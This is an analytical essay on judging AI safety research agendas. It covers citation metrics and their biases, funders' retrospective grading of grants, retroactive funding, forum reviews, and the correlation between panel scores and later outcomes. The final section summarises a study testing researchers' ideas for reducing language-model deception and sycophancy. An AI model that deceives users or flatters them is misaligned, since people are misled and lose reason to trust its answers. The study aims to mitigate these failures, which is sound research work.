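Counting academic citations favors Timaeus over Apollo. Papers that use the LLC cite it formally, while a system card may describe Apollo's tests without citing any paper. Databases that cover only journals and conferences also omit system cards, so all 16 of Apollo's entries could add nothing to its count. A program that ranked the two teams by citations could easily put Timaeus ahead, although only Apollo's work has reached developers.

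Apollo in effect offers a service that developers can use immediately, whereas Timaeus is trying to explain how training works. If the explanation succeeds, it could be much more valuable, but only later, so it would be unfair to conclude that Apollo's agenda is better. A full citation comparison would need counts for both teams from the same database on the same day. MATS publishes only a program-wide total of more than 7,400 citations for more than 150 papers. That is about 49 per paper, but a funder can't tell from the average which teams earned the citations or what the citing papers did with the work.

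### Differences between fields and popular topics

Citation habits vary enormously between fields. In *Universality of Citation Distributions* (2008), Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano found that papers with 100 citations were about 50 times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. They also found that most of the difference disappeared when they divided each paper's citations by the average for its field:

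normalized citations = citations ÷ average citations in the field

A mathematics paper with 12 citations in a field that averages 4 would score 3, while a machine learning paper with 60 citations in a field that averages 30 would score 2. But the score depends on which field the assessor chooses, and a paper on the LLC could belong to statistics, interpretability or AI safety. The assessor also has to compare papers published in the same year, because new papers in a growing field have more potential citers than old ones had. The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) found that the number of AI safety publications had been growing since 2016.

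Popular topics cause the same problem within AI safety. If each of the 57 outputs on red-teaming in Arb Research's review cited the paper that started the agenda, that paper would gain 57 citations in a year, while the first paper on Scientist AI would gain only two. An assessor can correct for this by comparing each paper only with others on its topic. But then a paper with twice the average citations for red-teaming would score 2 whether red-teaming prevented disasters or did nothing. The assessor would still need a model or a panel to estimate the topic's importance.

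### Self-citation in a small community

In *A Macro Study of Self-Citation*, Aksnes (2003) examined more than 45,000 Norwegian publications and found that 36% of citations in the first three years came from the papers' own authors. The share fell over longer periods. Self-citation therefore most distorts the first citation counts available to a program.

An assessor can subtract self-citations, but those self-citations may already have attracted citations from other people. In *Does Self-Citation Pay?* (2007), Fowler and Aksnes estimated that each extra self-citation led to about one more citation from others after one year and about three after five years. Part of this could be because authors cite themselves more when they are working on something that also interests others.

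In AI safety, the bigger problem is that many citations come from people who work together. Ji and colleagues list nine earlier studies that estimate the local learning coefficient (LLC) or use related methods. Timaeus claims four of them as its own in a review of its research, and its head of research, Daniel Murfet, co-wrote a fifth. So at least five of the nine don't show uptake by outside researchers, though in a database they would look like ordinary citations.

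Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how closed the wider community is. They started with about 102,000 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They used keywords and then a language model to narrow these to 6,442 papers on safety or ethics, where ethics means work on present harms such as bias. They then mapped who had written papers together and found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same camp. Their figures imply that about 47% of all collaborations joined two safety researchers, 36% joined two ethics researchers, and 17% joined one of each. If the same people had chosen partners at random, about 49% of collaborations would have crossed between the camps. Only 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the camps.

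Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship and avoided citations, which they considered a noisy signal, so their study doesn't show that safety researchers mostly cite each other. Still, people who rarely write with outsiders probably hear less about outsiders' work. Use of an agenda by the other camp would be better evidence of broad interest than another citation from a colleague.

Excluding citations from recent co-authors and colleagues works well for ordinary citations but badly for adoption. It would remove OpenAI's joint study with Apollo, although a company's decision to work with an outside team is a strong form of uptake. UK AISI researchers who joined Resolution would also count as insiders from then on. An assessor should therefore apply the rule to papers and judge partnerships separately.

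### Prestige and critical citations

A well-known author may get more citations for the same work. To test this, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) studied biomedical scientists who won a prestigious appointment at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. In *Matthew: Effect or Fable?*, they compared citations to papers the scientists wrote before the appointment with citations to similar papers by others. The appointment couldn't have improved papers that were already written, but citations to them rose. The increase was small and brief, and it was larger for papers whose quality was uncertain.

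That last result is a concern for AI safety, where quality is often hard to judge. MATS fellows write papers with established mentors, so some of the program's 7,400 citations may be due to the mentors' reputations. Neither normalization nor excluding colleagues corrects for this. Reading the citing passage helps somewhat, since a famous name can easily get a paper mentioned in an introduction but is a poor reason to spend months running its code.

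Reading the citing passage also shows whether it criticizes the work. In *Nonreplicable Publications Are Cited More Than Replicable Ones* (2021), Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied papers in psychology, economics and general science journals that other teams had tried to replicate. The papers that failed to replicate were cited more than those that succeeded, even after the failures became public. Only 12% of later citations to the failed findings acknowledged the failure. A result can therefore keep gaining citations when the field has good reason to doubt it. Other citations are openly critical, as when Ji and colleagues cite the LLC estimator and then explain what is wrong with it.

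### Late recognition of novel work

Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, examined research articles published in 2001 across all disciplines. They called a paper novel if its reference list combined journals that no earlier paper had combined, and they gave more weight to combinations of less closely related journals. Highly novel papers were more likely than others to be among the top 1% by citations in the long run, but less likely to be highly cited in the short run. They also tended to appear in less prestigious journals, and their citation counts varied more.

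A program that replaced its panel with two-year citation counts would therefore probably still penalize novelty, as Boudreau and colleagues found judges do.

Some papers wait much longer. In *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science* (2015), Ke, Ferrara, Radicchi and Flammini looked for papers that others had ignored for years before suddenly citing them. Their measure draws a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to its citations in its best year, then adds up how far the paper fell below the line:

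B = sum over years of (citations on the line − actual citations) ÷ max(1, actual citations)

A paper that nobody cites for ten years and that then gets 20 citations in its best year has a B of 90, while one whose yearly citations climb steadily to 20 has a B of 0. Across 22 million papers, Ke and colleagues found that delayed recognition came in every degree, with no sharp divide between sleeping beauties and ordinary papers. Many papers eventually became important in another discipline.

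Timaeus's field, singular learning theory, also started slowly. Sumio Watanabe's main book on it appeared in 2009, and the estimator that made it usable on modern networks came 14 years later. None of the three corrections can reveal uptake that hasn't happened yet. The most a program can do is record a new agenda's early citations without treating a low number as failure, and check again after five or ten years.

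### Forum posts and private work

Databases also miss uptake that has already happened. Hoogland and his colleagues first proposed developmental interpretability in a forum post, and later papers tested its predictions. Somebody who read the post and changed their research plans would leave no trace in a journal index. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints, partly because they aren't peer reviewed and partly to avoid counting papers twice. That makes sense for a study of conferences, but applying the same rule to uptake would exclude much of the outside work on the LLC until a conference accepted it.

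Uptake inside companies can be invisible. A developer might adopt a training technique from a public post and keep that secret to protect its lead or its security. To find some of the missing uptake, an assessor would have to search forums, system cards and code repositories by hand, then ask developers. Teams with friends at a company would still find it easier to prove that the company uses their work.

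### How many independent decisions

Supporters of uptake as a measure can reply that its faults matter less when many people choose the same work. A panel has four or ten judges with a few hours each. If fifty teams build on a result, each has committed months of work to it, and many will notice if it doesn't hold up. The teams' errors in judgment should partly cancel out, so one researcher's loyalty to a friend or a famous laboratory won't make much difference.

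This is a good argument to the extent that the decisions are independent. If the typical correlation between two users' decisions is r, then n users carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

effective number of users = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If the correlation between users is 0.2, fifty users provide less evidence than five independent ones, and even a thousand provide no more than five would. If the correlation is 0.02, fifty provide about as much as 25 independent users. Researchers who share mentors, funders and offices are probably closer to the first case, so a few users from elsewhere can be better evidence than a long list of citations from Berkeley. The LLC studies from Hyderabad, Los Angeles and Pisa are especially informative for this reason, although two of them also found problems with the method.

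## Funders' grades of past grants

To judge whether a team's work was worth what it cost, someone has to go back to the grant, compare what the team planned with what it did, and grade the project. A funder can't determine this from outside use of the work.

### Promises, expectations and value for money

An evaluator starts with the application, the budget and the funder's reasons for approving the grant. They then look for results in publications, progress reports and interviews, estimate what would have happened without the grant, and choose a grade. The grade could mean that the grantee did what they promised, that the project beat expectations, or that it was worth the money.

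Suppose a funder gives a team $50,000 to test a new way to detect when a language model is lying, and thinks the method has a 20% chance of working. The team runs every experiment it planned, and the method fails. The team did what it promised. The project didn't fall short of expectations either, because the funder thought failure was likely. It may even have been worth the money, if publishing the result saved other teams from trying the same method.

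Value for money is the hardest to judge:

value for money = value of the results × share due to the grant ÷ cost

A quality weight needs to measure how much a project turned out to be worth, and a grade for beating expectations can't replace that. If a funder expected one project to be worth 1 and another to be worth 100, and they turned out to be worth 2 and 50, the first beat expectations and the second fell short. But the second is worth 25 times as much as the first.

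### Sempere's review of the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund made mostly small grants, many to individuals and new projects. In 2021, Nuño Sempere graded the fund's grants from November 2018 and April 2019 in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something. He briefly searched for each grantee on Google and two forums and drew his conclusions mainly from what he found. He wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation with a small part of the effort.

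| Grade | Grants | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped for | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |
| Total | 23 | $803,650 |

Eleven of the 23 grants met or beat expectations. Whether that is a good result depends on the six grants he knew very little about:

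| Treatment of the six grants | Successful share of grants | Successful share of money |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 48% | 41% |
| Leave them out | 65% | 63% |
| Count them as successes | 74% | 76% |

Counting every grant with an unknown outcome as a failure is too harsh, because when Sempere followed up on some grants that had left no trace online, he found that a few had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Leaving these grants out is accurate only if they did as well as the rest, but they were larger, at about $48,000 each compared with $30,000, and may have differed in other ways. Sempere also set aside five more grants, worth $195,000 in total, because of perceived conflicts of interest. If those five could also have either succeeded or failed, the successful share of all 28 grants is between 39% and 79%.

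Sempere gave "a 30 to 40% success rate" without explaining how he calculated it. The closest figure in the table is 41%, the share of the money that went to grants that met or beat expectations.

Many of the grants paid for something other than research agendas, so none of these percentages is a success rate for agendas. One $50,000 grant supported a community center in Moscow. Sempere graded that grant as successful as expected, largely on the organizer's own account. *Long-Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) also describes grants for a one-day biosecurity summit and a postdoc on the psychology of people who care about the long-term future. Sempere told a reader that individual researchers had mostly done well, and that those who hadn't seemed to have had vaguer plans. He added that he might be calling their plans vague because they had failed.

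Sempere graded a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, as more successful than expected. Miles's videos had averaged about 20,000 views before the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000. Sempere put the cost at about 7 cents per view. Miles also had about $12,000 a year from supporters, so the fund couldn't claim all the credit, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents per view would be cheap. Still, the grade settles little about the grant's value. Sempere noted that this probably depends on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some broader change in society, which he couldn't measure.

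Readers of the review drew different conclusions from the grades. One thought so many successes meant the fund was taking too few risks. Another pointed out that about as many grants had beaten expectations as had missed them, which suggests the fund's expectations were accurate. Sempere was disappointed but thought the fund might have taken the right amount of risk. The grades can't settle the disagreement because they don't measure how large each success was. As one reader noted, a single grant could have produced 99% of the total value, and it could be one that fell short of expectations.

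### What funders have published since

The head of EA Funds, which ran the Long-Term Future Fund, welcomed the review and suggested paying $2,000 for any evaluation that won enough votes on the Effective Altruism Forum, whatever it concluded. He admitted people could game this. One of the fund's managers later wrote that the fund had commissioned some retrospective evaluations but was unhappy with the results and looking for a better approach. The manager wanted to grade technical AI safety grants separately from governance and field-building grants, and to divide the technical grants further by area or by view of the risk. Another manager said public retrospectives would be among their top priorities if they had more time.

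In a report on grants from May 2023 to March 2024, the fund's managers Zhang, Parikh and colleagues described the outcomes of several grants they had chosen to highlight. A $1,500 grant for computing time led to a published benchmark, which showed that models trained to follow instructions on easy tasks don't automatically do so on hard ones. A $40,680 grant paid a master's student's tuition, and the student published several papers and got into four of the six PhD programs he applied to.

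In a third case, an expert disputed the grade. The fund had given $40,000 to an independent researcher who went on to work on sparse coding, the interpretability technique that became so crowded. Linch Zhang, the report's main author, thought the sparse-coding work by independent researchers and Anthropic was among the most meaningful advances of 2023. A senior researcher who saw a draft strongly disagreed. The two groups had published at about the same time, and the senior researcher thought only Anthropic's evidence was strong enough for others to build on. Zhang found the objection plausible but said he lacked the expertise to judge it. If the senior researcher is right, the grant may have had little marginal value even if the work was sound.

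By August 2026, the managers had decided to close the fund. *Closing the LTFF* describes where the remaining money will go but doesn't grade past grants. It says a new team won't inherit the fund's name because the track record mostly reflects the judgment of particular people. For the same reason, grades of the fund's old grants are more useful for judging its former managers, some of whom will keep making grants elsewhere, than for judging its successor.

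Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gives far more money. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the organization's funding for technical AI safety rose from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. The letter lists a $250,000 grant made in 2019 to the student side project that became MATS as one of the organization's biggest wins. The first MATS cohort had five fellows, and the letter cites MATS's claim that more than 80% of its alumni now work full-time in AI safety and security.

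That grant was probably an excellent bet, but readers can't tell from a list of successes how many similar bets failed. The evidence of success is also the program's own count of alumni in jobs, so the funder's grade partly repeats the kind of number it should check. The chief executive discloses in a footnote that his wife works at MATS.

Some smaller funders report on their grants one at a time. *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* covers grants from the blog Astral Codex Ten, including ones outside AI safety. The entry on a study of gender inequality, for example, describes fieldwork in several parts of the world and visiting positions at Stanford and Chicago. Updates like this are good evidence that a project happened, but a reader would still have to estimate whether it was worth the money.

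### How closely the Survival and Flourishing Fund looks

A later grade is more informative if the original decision was careful, because the evaluator can then compare the results with clear expectations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which mostly directs money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, has published an unusually detailed account of how it decides. It calls its method the S-Process, where S stands for simulation.

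The funders choose a group of "recommenders" for each round. For every application that interests them, recommenders draw a curve showing how much good each additional dollar would do. They discuss their disagreements over several meetings and adjust the curves. Tallinn draws similar curves for how much he wants to defer to each recommender. In the version the fund used in 2021, software then simulated the recommenders taking turns giving $1,000 to whichever project ranked highest on their own curves. Tallinn can adjust the final amounts.

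So a project can get a large grant if one recommender is enthusiastic, even if most of the others are not. Similarly, according to Zhang and colleagues, the Long-Term Future Fund leaned toward approving a grant when one manager was very excited and the others were neutral, because this seemed more likely than seeking consensus to find big successes. A funder with this policy should expect more failures, which is another reason not to grade such a funder by its share of successful grants.

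In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025), twelve recommenders in three tracks recommended a total of $34.33 million. The three recommenders in the Freedom Track, which looks for ways to avoid concentrated power, recommended $1,002,000 for PIBBSS, a research organization, while the six in the Main Track recommended $12,000. For SecureDNA, the Main Track recommended $1,423,000 and the Freedom Track $77,000. The tracks' different aims may explain part of these gaps, but a group's total still depended on who was judging that year.

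The Survival and Flourishing Fund also grades people who make grants. About 40 "speculators", who had roughly $20 million in total in early 2025, can approve quick grants before a round begins. The fund's *Ongoing Speculation Grant Announcement* explains that each speculator's budget can later grow or shrink, depending on how the S-Process values those grants. This rewards good judgment without anyone publishing a bad grade. But the S-Process often values a grant within months, before most research has produced results, so speculators have a reason to guess what the next recommenders will like. In 2025, the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute had already received $235,000 when the recommenders settled on $85,000. This lower valuation was not a finding that the institute's work had failed.

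*Regranting in 2026* (2026) argues for a similar system, in which a platform gives budgets to people with specialized knowledge and increases the budgets of those who make good grants. This system still requires someone to decide which grants were good.

Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund have little time for each application. They must at least skim every application that has received a speculation grant, but they don't have to evaluate it fully. Zvi (2025), who was a recommender in 2021, 2024 and 2025, calls the process "highly time constrained" in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025*. In the last two rounds he worked well beyond the required hours but still couldn't seriously investigate all the promising applications, so he relied substantially on heuristics. The 2025 announcement lists nearly 90 recommended projects. Spending two hours on each would take a recommender more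 than four weeks of full-time work, even without the applications that got nothing. A grant from the fund is evidence that at least one informed person liked the project, but it doesn't mean anyone checked the team's results.

### Paying for results

A retrospective grade can also determine how much a buyer pays. In retroactive funding, the buyer estimates what completed work was worth and bases the payment on that estimate. Kuhn, in *Explaining impact purchases*, compares this to an ordinary grant in which the money arrives after the work.

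Paul Christiano and Katja Grace ran an early test in which they offered to buy "certificates of impact", each a share of the good done by a finished project. *Impact purchase first round results* (2015) reports eight submissions. Christiano and Grace declined to evaluate three, because they couldn't separate the seller's contribution from other people's or couldn't estimate the value of mentoring. They evaluated the other five and bought 50% of Kuhn's blog post on donation matching for $600, and 3% of Oliver Habryka's work organizing parties for fans of a novel for $400.

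They estimated that donation matching moved about $500,000 a year in their community, and that a complete understanding of it would improve the results by about $6,000 a year. They thought Kuhn's post provided a thirtieth of that understanding and would matter for three years:

$6,000 × 3 ÷ 30 = $600

To value the parties, they multiplied 1,300 guests by $15 and credited Habryka with a quarter of the total, or about $5,000. They used these estimates only to compare projects, not as prices. The parties were worth about eight times as much as the post by these estimates, but about eleven times as much by the prices actually paid.

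Although Christiano and Grace could read the post and check the attendance lists, nearly every number in the calculation was still a guess. Hindsight shows whether a project happened and what it produced, but it helps much less in estimating how much better the project made the world. If the post had provided a tenth of a full understanding instead of a thirtieth, its value would have tripled. They also found it hard to evaluate projects quickly enough to justify the effort when they were spending only $1,000. They expected this to get easier once there were going rates for similar work.

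Most researchers can't wait a year or two to be paid. Manifund has tried to solve this by letting investors buy impact certificates at the start. The founder gets money to do the project, and the investors get a share of whatever a retroactive funder later pays. In a trial with small forecasting projects, one participant calculated that investors had put in about $26,000 for impact worth roughly $21,000 to $31,000, excluding a stake that a founder had kept. On those figures, investors as a group about broke even. The same participant thought $50,000 was an absurd figure for some interface mock-ups and connecting code, so people could disagree widely about a project even after seeing the finished work.

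Optimism, a network that makes transactions on the Ethereum blockchain cheaper, has used retroactive funding on a much larger scale. It pays for software and education that its users have already benefited from. In the first round, in late 2021, a small group of voters divided $1 million among 58 projects. The third round, which ended in January 2024, distributed 30 million of the network's tokens to 501 projects. Each project needed at least 17 votes to receive anything, and its reward depended on the median amount that voters proposed for it.

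Voters in the third round had more than 600 applications to review, which would take over 100 hours at ten minutes each. In the next round, Optimism asked voters to choose which measures of usage should count, and a formula calculated the rewards. This greatly reduced the work but favored projects whose value showed up in transactions. AI safety has no comparable record of usage, so a similar formula would probably have to rely on citations or downloads.

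Retroactive funding can also encourage harmful projects. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing 100 units of good or 300 units of harm. Its expected value is −100, so nobody should start it. But a buyer pays for the good outcome and nothing for the bad one, so the project's expected value to an investor is 50. A buyer would therefore have to ask whether a successful project had been a reasonable risk at the start, and refuse to pay if it hadn't.

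Zvi likes a looser version of retroactive funding, in which funders give people unconditional grants based on what they have already done. He wants people who make big contributions to be able to expect a reward. Funders wouldn't have to price each piece of work, but they would have to notice the right people.

### LessWrong's annual review

Every year since December 2019, users of LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers publish, have graded posts from the previous calendar year. Users first nominate posts that have held up well. Anyone can then write a review, and authors often say what they now think they got wrong. Finally, established users vote for or against posts.

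Each voter has a limited number of points, and strong votes cost disproportionately more:

cost of a vote of strength n = n × (n + 1) ÷ 2

A vote of 1 uses 1 point, a vote of 4 uses 10, and the strongest vote, 9, uses 45. Voters therefore have to choose which posts they care about most. But, like a five-point scale, this system hides large differences, because nobody can give one post more than nine times the support they give any other post they vote for.

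The main advantage is the delay, because a post that was exciting for a week may have had no effect a year later, and by then reviewers can point to a follow-up experiment or a failed prediction. The review also covers blog posts, which citation databases often miss. But many voters won't have the background to check a technical post, and they belong to the same community as the authors. A team that publishes only papers may not appear. The votes apply to single posts and don't account for cost, so a program that wanted to grade a research lead would have to combine several posts and decide how much of each was the lead's own work.

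### Objections to grading past grants

Funders have a reason to grade their own grants generously, since a bad grade reflects on the person who approved the grant, but they don't always do so. In 2022, the Long-Term Future Fund approved $100,000 for a video game about a well-known problem in AI safety. The manager who had evaluated the application later wrote publicly that the grant looked bad in retrospect, although such failures are normal for early ventures. But he was responding to a critic who had singled it out, and a fund that grades only the grants people complain about will misjudge its overall record.

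It would be better to have an outside evaluator grade a random sample of grants. The Long-Term Future Fund's managers planned to have outside groups do most of their evaluations, though these groups would probably come from the same community and so know the field. One commenter guessed that a fund might reasonably spend 2% to 8% of its budget on evaluation. A cheaper safeguard is for funders to write down how likely they think different outcomes are before they pay. A funder can't easily explain it away if projects it gave a 70% chance of success succeed only 30% of the time.

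The Long-Term Future Fund asked grantees for a progress report every six months and used the reports when it considered further grants, so a grantee who admitted failure risked losing income. One reader suggested a short form in which grantees compare their results with their original plans, and a person audits some answers at random. Audits would catch invented results, but not a grantee who truthfully reports five papers and leaves out that the main idea didn't work, so an evaluator should also talk to people who tried to use the results.

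Sempere worried most about harm to grantees. He showed his individual grades to some of the fund's managers but left them out of the public version, because most of the people who failed had probably taken good risks. A wrong grade based on a quick search could also damage someone's reputation. These risks are a serious reason not to publish individual grades, but a weaker reason not to grade at all. A funder can publish totals for each type of grant and name only grantees who agree. It can also grade whether the bet was sensible separately from how it turned out, so that a researcher who ran a good experiment with a negative result doesn't look like someone who did nothing.

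Privacy makes it harder for outsiders to check the totals. In the report by Zhang and colleagues, 25 grantees whose grants totaled $790,251 asked the fund to leave out their names, and another 13, whose grants totaled $529,819, asked for no public report at all. Some may have had good reasons, such as doing research that could help someone build a weapon. Zhang suspected that others just found it annoying to have a public funder.

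Without published grades, people often treat renewed funding as a sign of success. Renewal is some evidence of success, because the funder has usually seen the earlier work. The Long-Term Future Fund gave Robert Miles another $121,575 after years of support, and its managers said they had been consistently happy with his progress, even though he had released no new videos for most of the previous year. But renewal also depends on how much money is available. The fund raised its standards in late 2022 and again in 2023, then lowered them when donations recovered, so the same project could have won a renewal one year and lost it the next. In the 2021 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, money was so plentiful that a project mostly had to seem better than nothing to get funded.

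Renewal is better evidence of an agenda's quality when money is scarce and the new judges had no part in the earlier decision. The Survival and Flourishing Fund changes its recommenders every round and warns applicants that past funding doesn't guarantee more. Even so, a recommender who only has time to skim may take an earlier grant as a sign that someone else has checked the work.

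## Whether the measures agree

If expert panels, later uptake and funders' grades all measure the value of research, the same projects should tend to score well on all three. Most direct tests of this come from fields with far more data than AI safety, and these tests usually report the correlation between two measures.

### Panel scores and the output of medical grants

NIH, the US medical research agency, ranks grant applications by percentile, with 0 as the best score, and mostly funds them in order until the money runs out. Two researchers at Harvard and Boston University followed 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, and the citations to those papers through 2013. A score one standard deviation worse (about 10 percentile points) was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer papers, 14% fewer patents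 that drew on the work, and 22% fewer papers among the top 0.1% by citations.

A panel could get results like these just by favoring famous applicants, so the researchers compared grants that the same committee judged in the same year, and adjusted for each applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Adjusting for publications reduced the difference in citations from about 20% to 15%, and the other adjustments hardly changed it. The reviewers apparently learned something from the proposals that wasn't in the applicants' records.

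In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalyzed the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Each point of improvement in the score was associated with about 10 more citations, but the scores explained only about 1% of the variation between grants. Choosing the grant with the better score from a pair, one from the more cited half and one from the less cited half, would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with a score of 0, the best possible, 334 produced no citations.

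The two analyses are compatible. The average grant in the full sample had 291 citations, so a 15% difference is about 44 citations. Because the standard deviation between grants was 574, a difference of that size is clear in the averages of thousands of grants but almost impossible to detect in a single grant. A large funder can therefore use panel scores to improve its whole portfolio without being able to tell which grants will succeed.

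Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could identify the top 20% of applications and let NIH choose among them at random. Their figures imply that grants chosen this way would receive fewer citations than grants chosen by score. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 20, funding the better-scored half would improve the average score by 5 points over a random choice, which corresponds to nearly 50 more citations per grant. The real difference may be smaller, because they found clearly higher citations only for scores of 2 or better. They also couldn't adjust for the year of each grant, and newer grants tend to have both better scores and more citations.

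### Why correlations shrink among funded work

Neither analysis includes the applications that NIH rejected. Leaving them out can hide much of a panel's skill, as a made-up example with ten proposals shows:

| | | | | | | | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Later value | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 10 | 8 |

Across all ten proposals, the correlation between score and value is 0.90. But if a funder supports only the four with the highest scores, and nobody learns what the other six would have achieved, the correlation can be measured only among those four, where it is exactly 0. An evaluator who sees only the funded proposals would conclude that the panel was guessing, even though it picked the four best.

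Statisticians call this range restriction, and it is usually milder than in the example. If scores and values follow a bell curve and have an overall correlation of 0.5, the correlation falls to about 0.27 among the top quarter.

Seven years after running the two-committee experiment at NeurIPS, Cortes and Lawrence looked up citations for that year's accepted and rejected submissions. Among the 414 accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' quality scores and citations (on a logarithmic scale) was 0.05, indistinguishable from zero. They traced 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers, and among these the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted ones.

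They concluded that reviewers are better at recognizing weak papers than strong ones. Range restriction explains part of this difference. If the conference had accepted papers strictly by score and the overall correlation were 0.3, we would expect a correlation of about 0.22 among the rejected papers and 0.15 among the accepted ones. The actual correlation among accepted papers was 0.05, about two standard errors below 0.15, so the reviewers may really have been worse at judging the stronger papers. The other 584 rejected papers could change this conclusion, since some may have disappeared because they were weak and others may just have new titles.

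Reviewers at the conference also said whether they thought each paper could have a major impact and how confident they were in their own review. Their answers about impact had a correlation of 0.16 with citations among accepted papers. Their confidence had the highest correlation of all, at 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that reviewers feel more confident about clearly written papers, which other researchers also find easier to use.

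The two committees agreed more on quality than on impact. Their average scores had a correlation of 0.55 for quality and 0.27 for impact. But the quality scores were the worse predictor of citations, so a program that kept only the questions on which its judges agreed could drop the more useful one.

### Single papers and whole institutions

Britain grades its universities' research in a national exercise called the Research Excellence Framework. In the 2014 round, expert reviewers gave each submitted paper, book or other output up to four stars. *The Metric Tide* (2015), a report from HEFCE, the body that distributed public funds to English universities, compared the stars for 149,670 outputs with 15 metrics, including citations, downloads and tweets. Even in the best case, one in four predictions from the metrics was a false positive. Agreement was weaker for recent papers on nearly every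 metric, which is a problem for a program that wants to judge its leads after two years.

Traag and Waltman (2018), in *Systematic analysis of agreement between metrics and peer review*, put the correlations in that report at about 0.2 to 0.4. Some later correlations for individual articles are higher. *Do altmetric scores reflect article quality* (2023) found that in three fields, reviewers' scores correlated above 0.5 with the number of people who had saved an article in Mendeley, a reference manager.

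Traag and Waltman objected that the exercise is meant to assess institutions, so they compared institutions instead of papers. For each institution, they calculated the share of its papers with four stars and the share among the 10% most cited in their field and year. The correlation between these shares was above 0.8 in five fields, including physics (0.86). If the government had used citations instead of reviewers, a typical physics department's share of four-star papers would have changed by about 3 percentage points. About 30% of papers across all fields had four stars.

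Agreement can rise this much because errors partly cancel when many papers are averaged. A reviewer may overrate one of a department's papers and underrate another, and one good paper may be unlucky with citations while another is lucky. But averaging helps only if the groups really differ in quality. Suppose that reviews and citations have a correlation of 0.2 for single papers, and that their errors are independent:

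| Papers averaged per group | All of the agreement comes from differences between groups | A quarter of it does | None of it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.87 | 0.20 |

In the last column, each group is a random collection of papers. Averaging then reduces the real differences in quality as fast as it reduces the errors, so the correlation never improves.

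A program with ten research leads is much closer to the single-paper case than to the institutions. Ranking its own leads means comparing individuals, so averaging helps little. Averaging over ten leads helps more when comparing whole programs, but the gain is limited unless the programs differ a lot. The table's figures also depend on no single paper dominating its group, whereas one star lead could dominate a small program.

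Totals can overstate how well the measures agree. In mathematics, Traag and Waltman found a correlation of 0.96 between the two measures when they used the total number of top papers at each institution, but 0.39 when they used the share of each institution's papers that were top papers. Large departments had more four-star papers and more highly cited papers mostly because they had more papers. Similarly, a program with 60 leads will usually score higher than one with six on total citations, panel points and successful grants, even if its leads are no better. The three totals would agree because each largely reflects the number of leads.

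The correlations for institutions may also be high partly because citations influenced the British reviewers, who had citation data in some fields and could have looked it up in others. When the two measures disagree, the disagreement doesn't show which one is wrong. Judging by citations would have given Aberystwyth University 255% more top physics papers than the reviewers did, and Traag and Waltman point out that nobody can say which figure is more accurate without a third, independent measure.

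### Predicting which AI ideas will work

Some AI research can be judged more directly than by citations, because anyone can run two methods on the same benchmark and see which scores higher. Wen and colleagues used this standard and found that their trained language model predicted the results better than experts did.

The model got 29 of 45 pairs of ideas right (64.4%), and the experts got 22 (48.9%). With so few pairs, the gap could plausibly be luck. The experts' result is the majority vote of five researchers, who each spent about nine minutes on a pair. Counting only the best expert on each topic raises the figure to 60%, but that overstates the experts' accuracy because it selects them by their scores on the same test.

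The individual experts agreed with their group's majority 75% of the time, which Wen and colleagues compare to the agreement between reviewers at NeurIPS. Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, so even five people flipping coins would agree with their majority about 69% of the time. The experts' agreement was therefore not far from what guessing would produce, and neither was their accuracy.

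The model's 77% accuracy on the full test set was not compared with human accuracy. On ideas from an unpublished set of 35 projects, the model was 63.6% accurate. The lower figure is probably a better guide to new agendas, because published papers mostly report comparisons in which somebody's new method did well. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) trains much smaller models on pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, to shortlist the stronger ideas before anyone implements them.

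### Thirty human ideas tested by experiment

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a study from Anthropic and its fellows program, tested safety ideas in particular. The study collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers for reducing seven kinds of bad behavior in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The researchers had worked on AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the behaviors. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea.

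Chen and colleagues implemented each idea, trained a small model with it three times, and measured the result on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark they calculated how much of the possible improvement the idea had achieved:

share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

They then combined the benchmark results with a geometric mean, so an idea scored 0 if it left any single benchmark unimproved. For example, an idea that closed half the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third would score 0, although its ordinary average would be 33%. An idea also scored 0 if it significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

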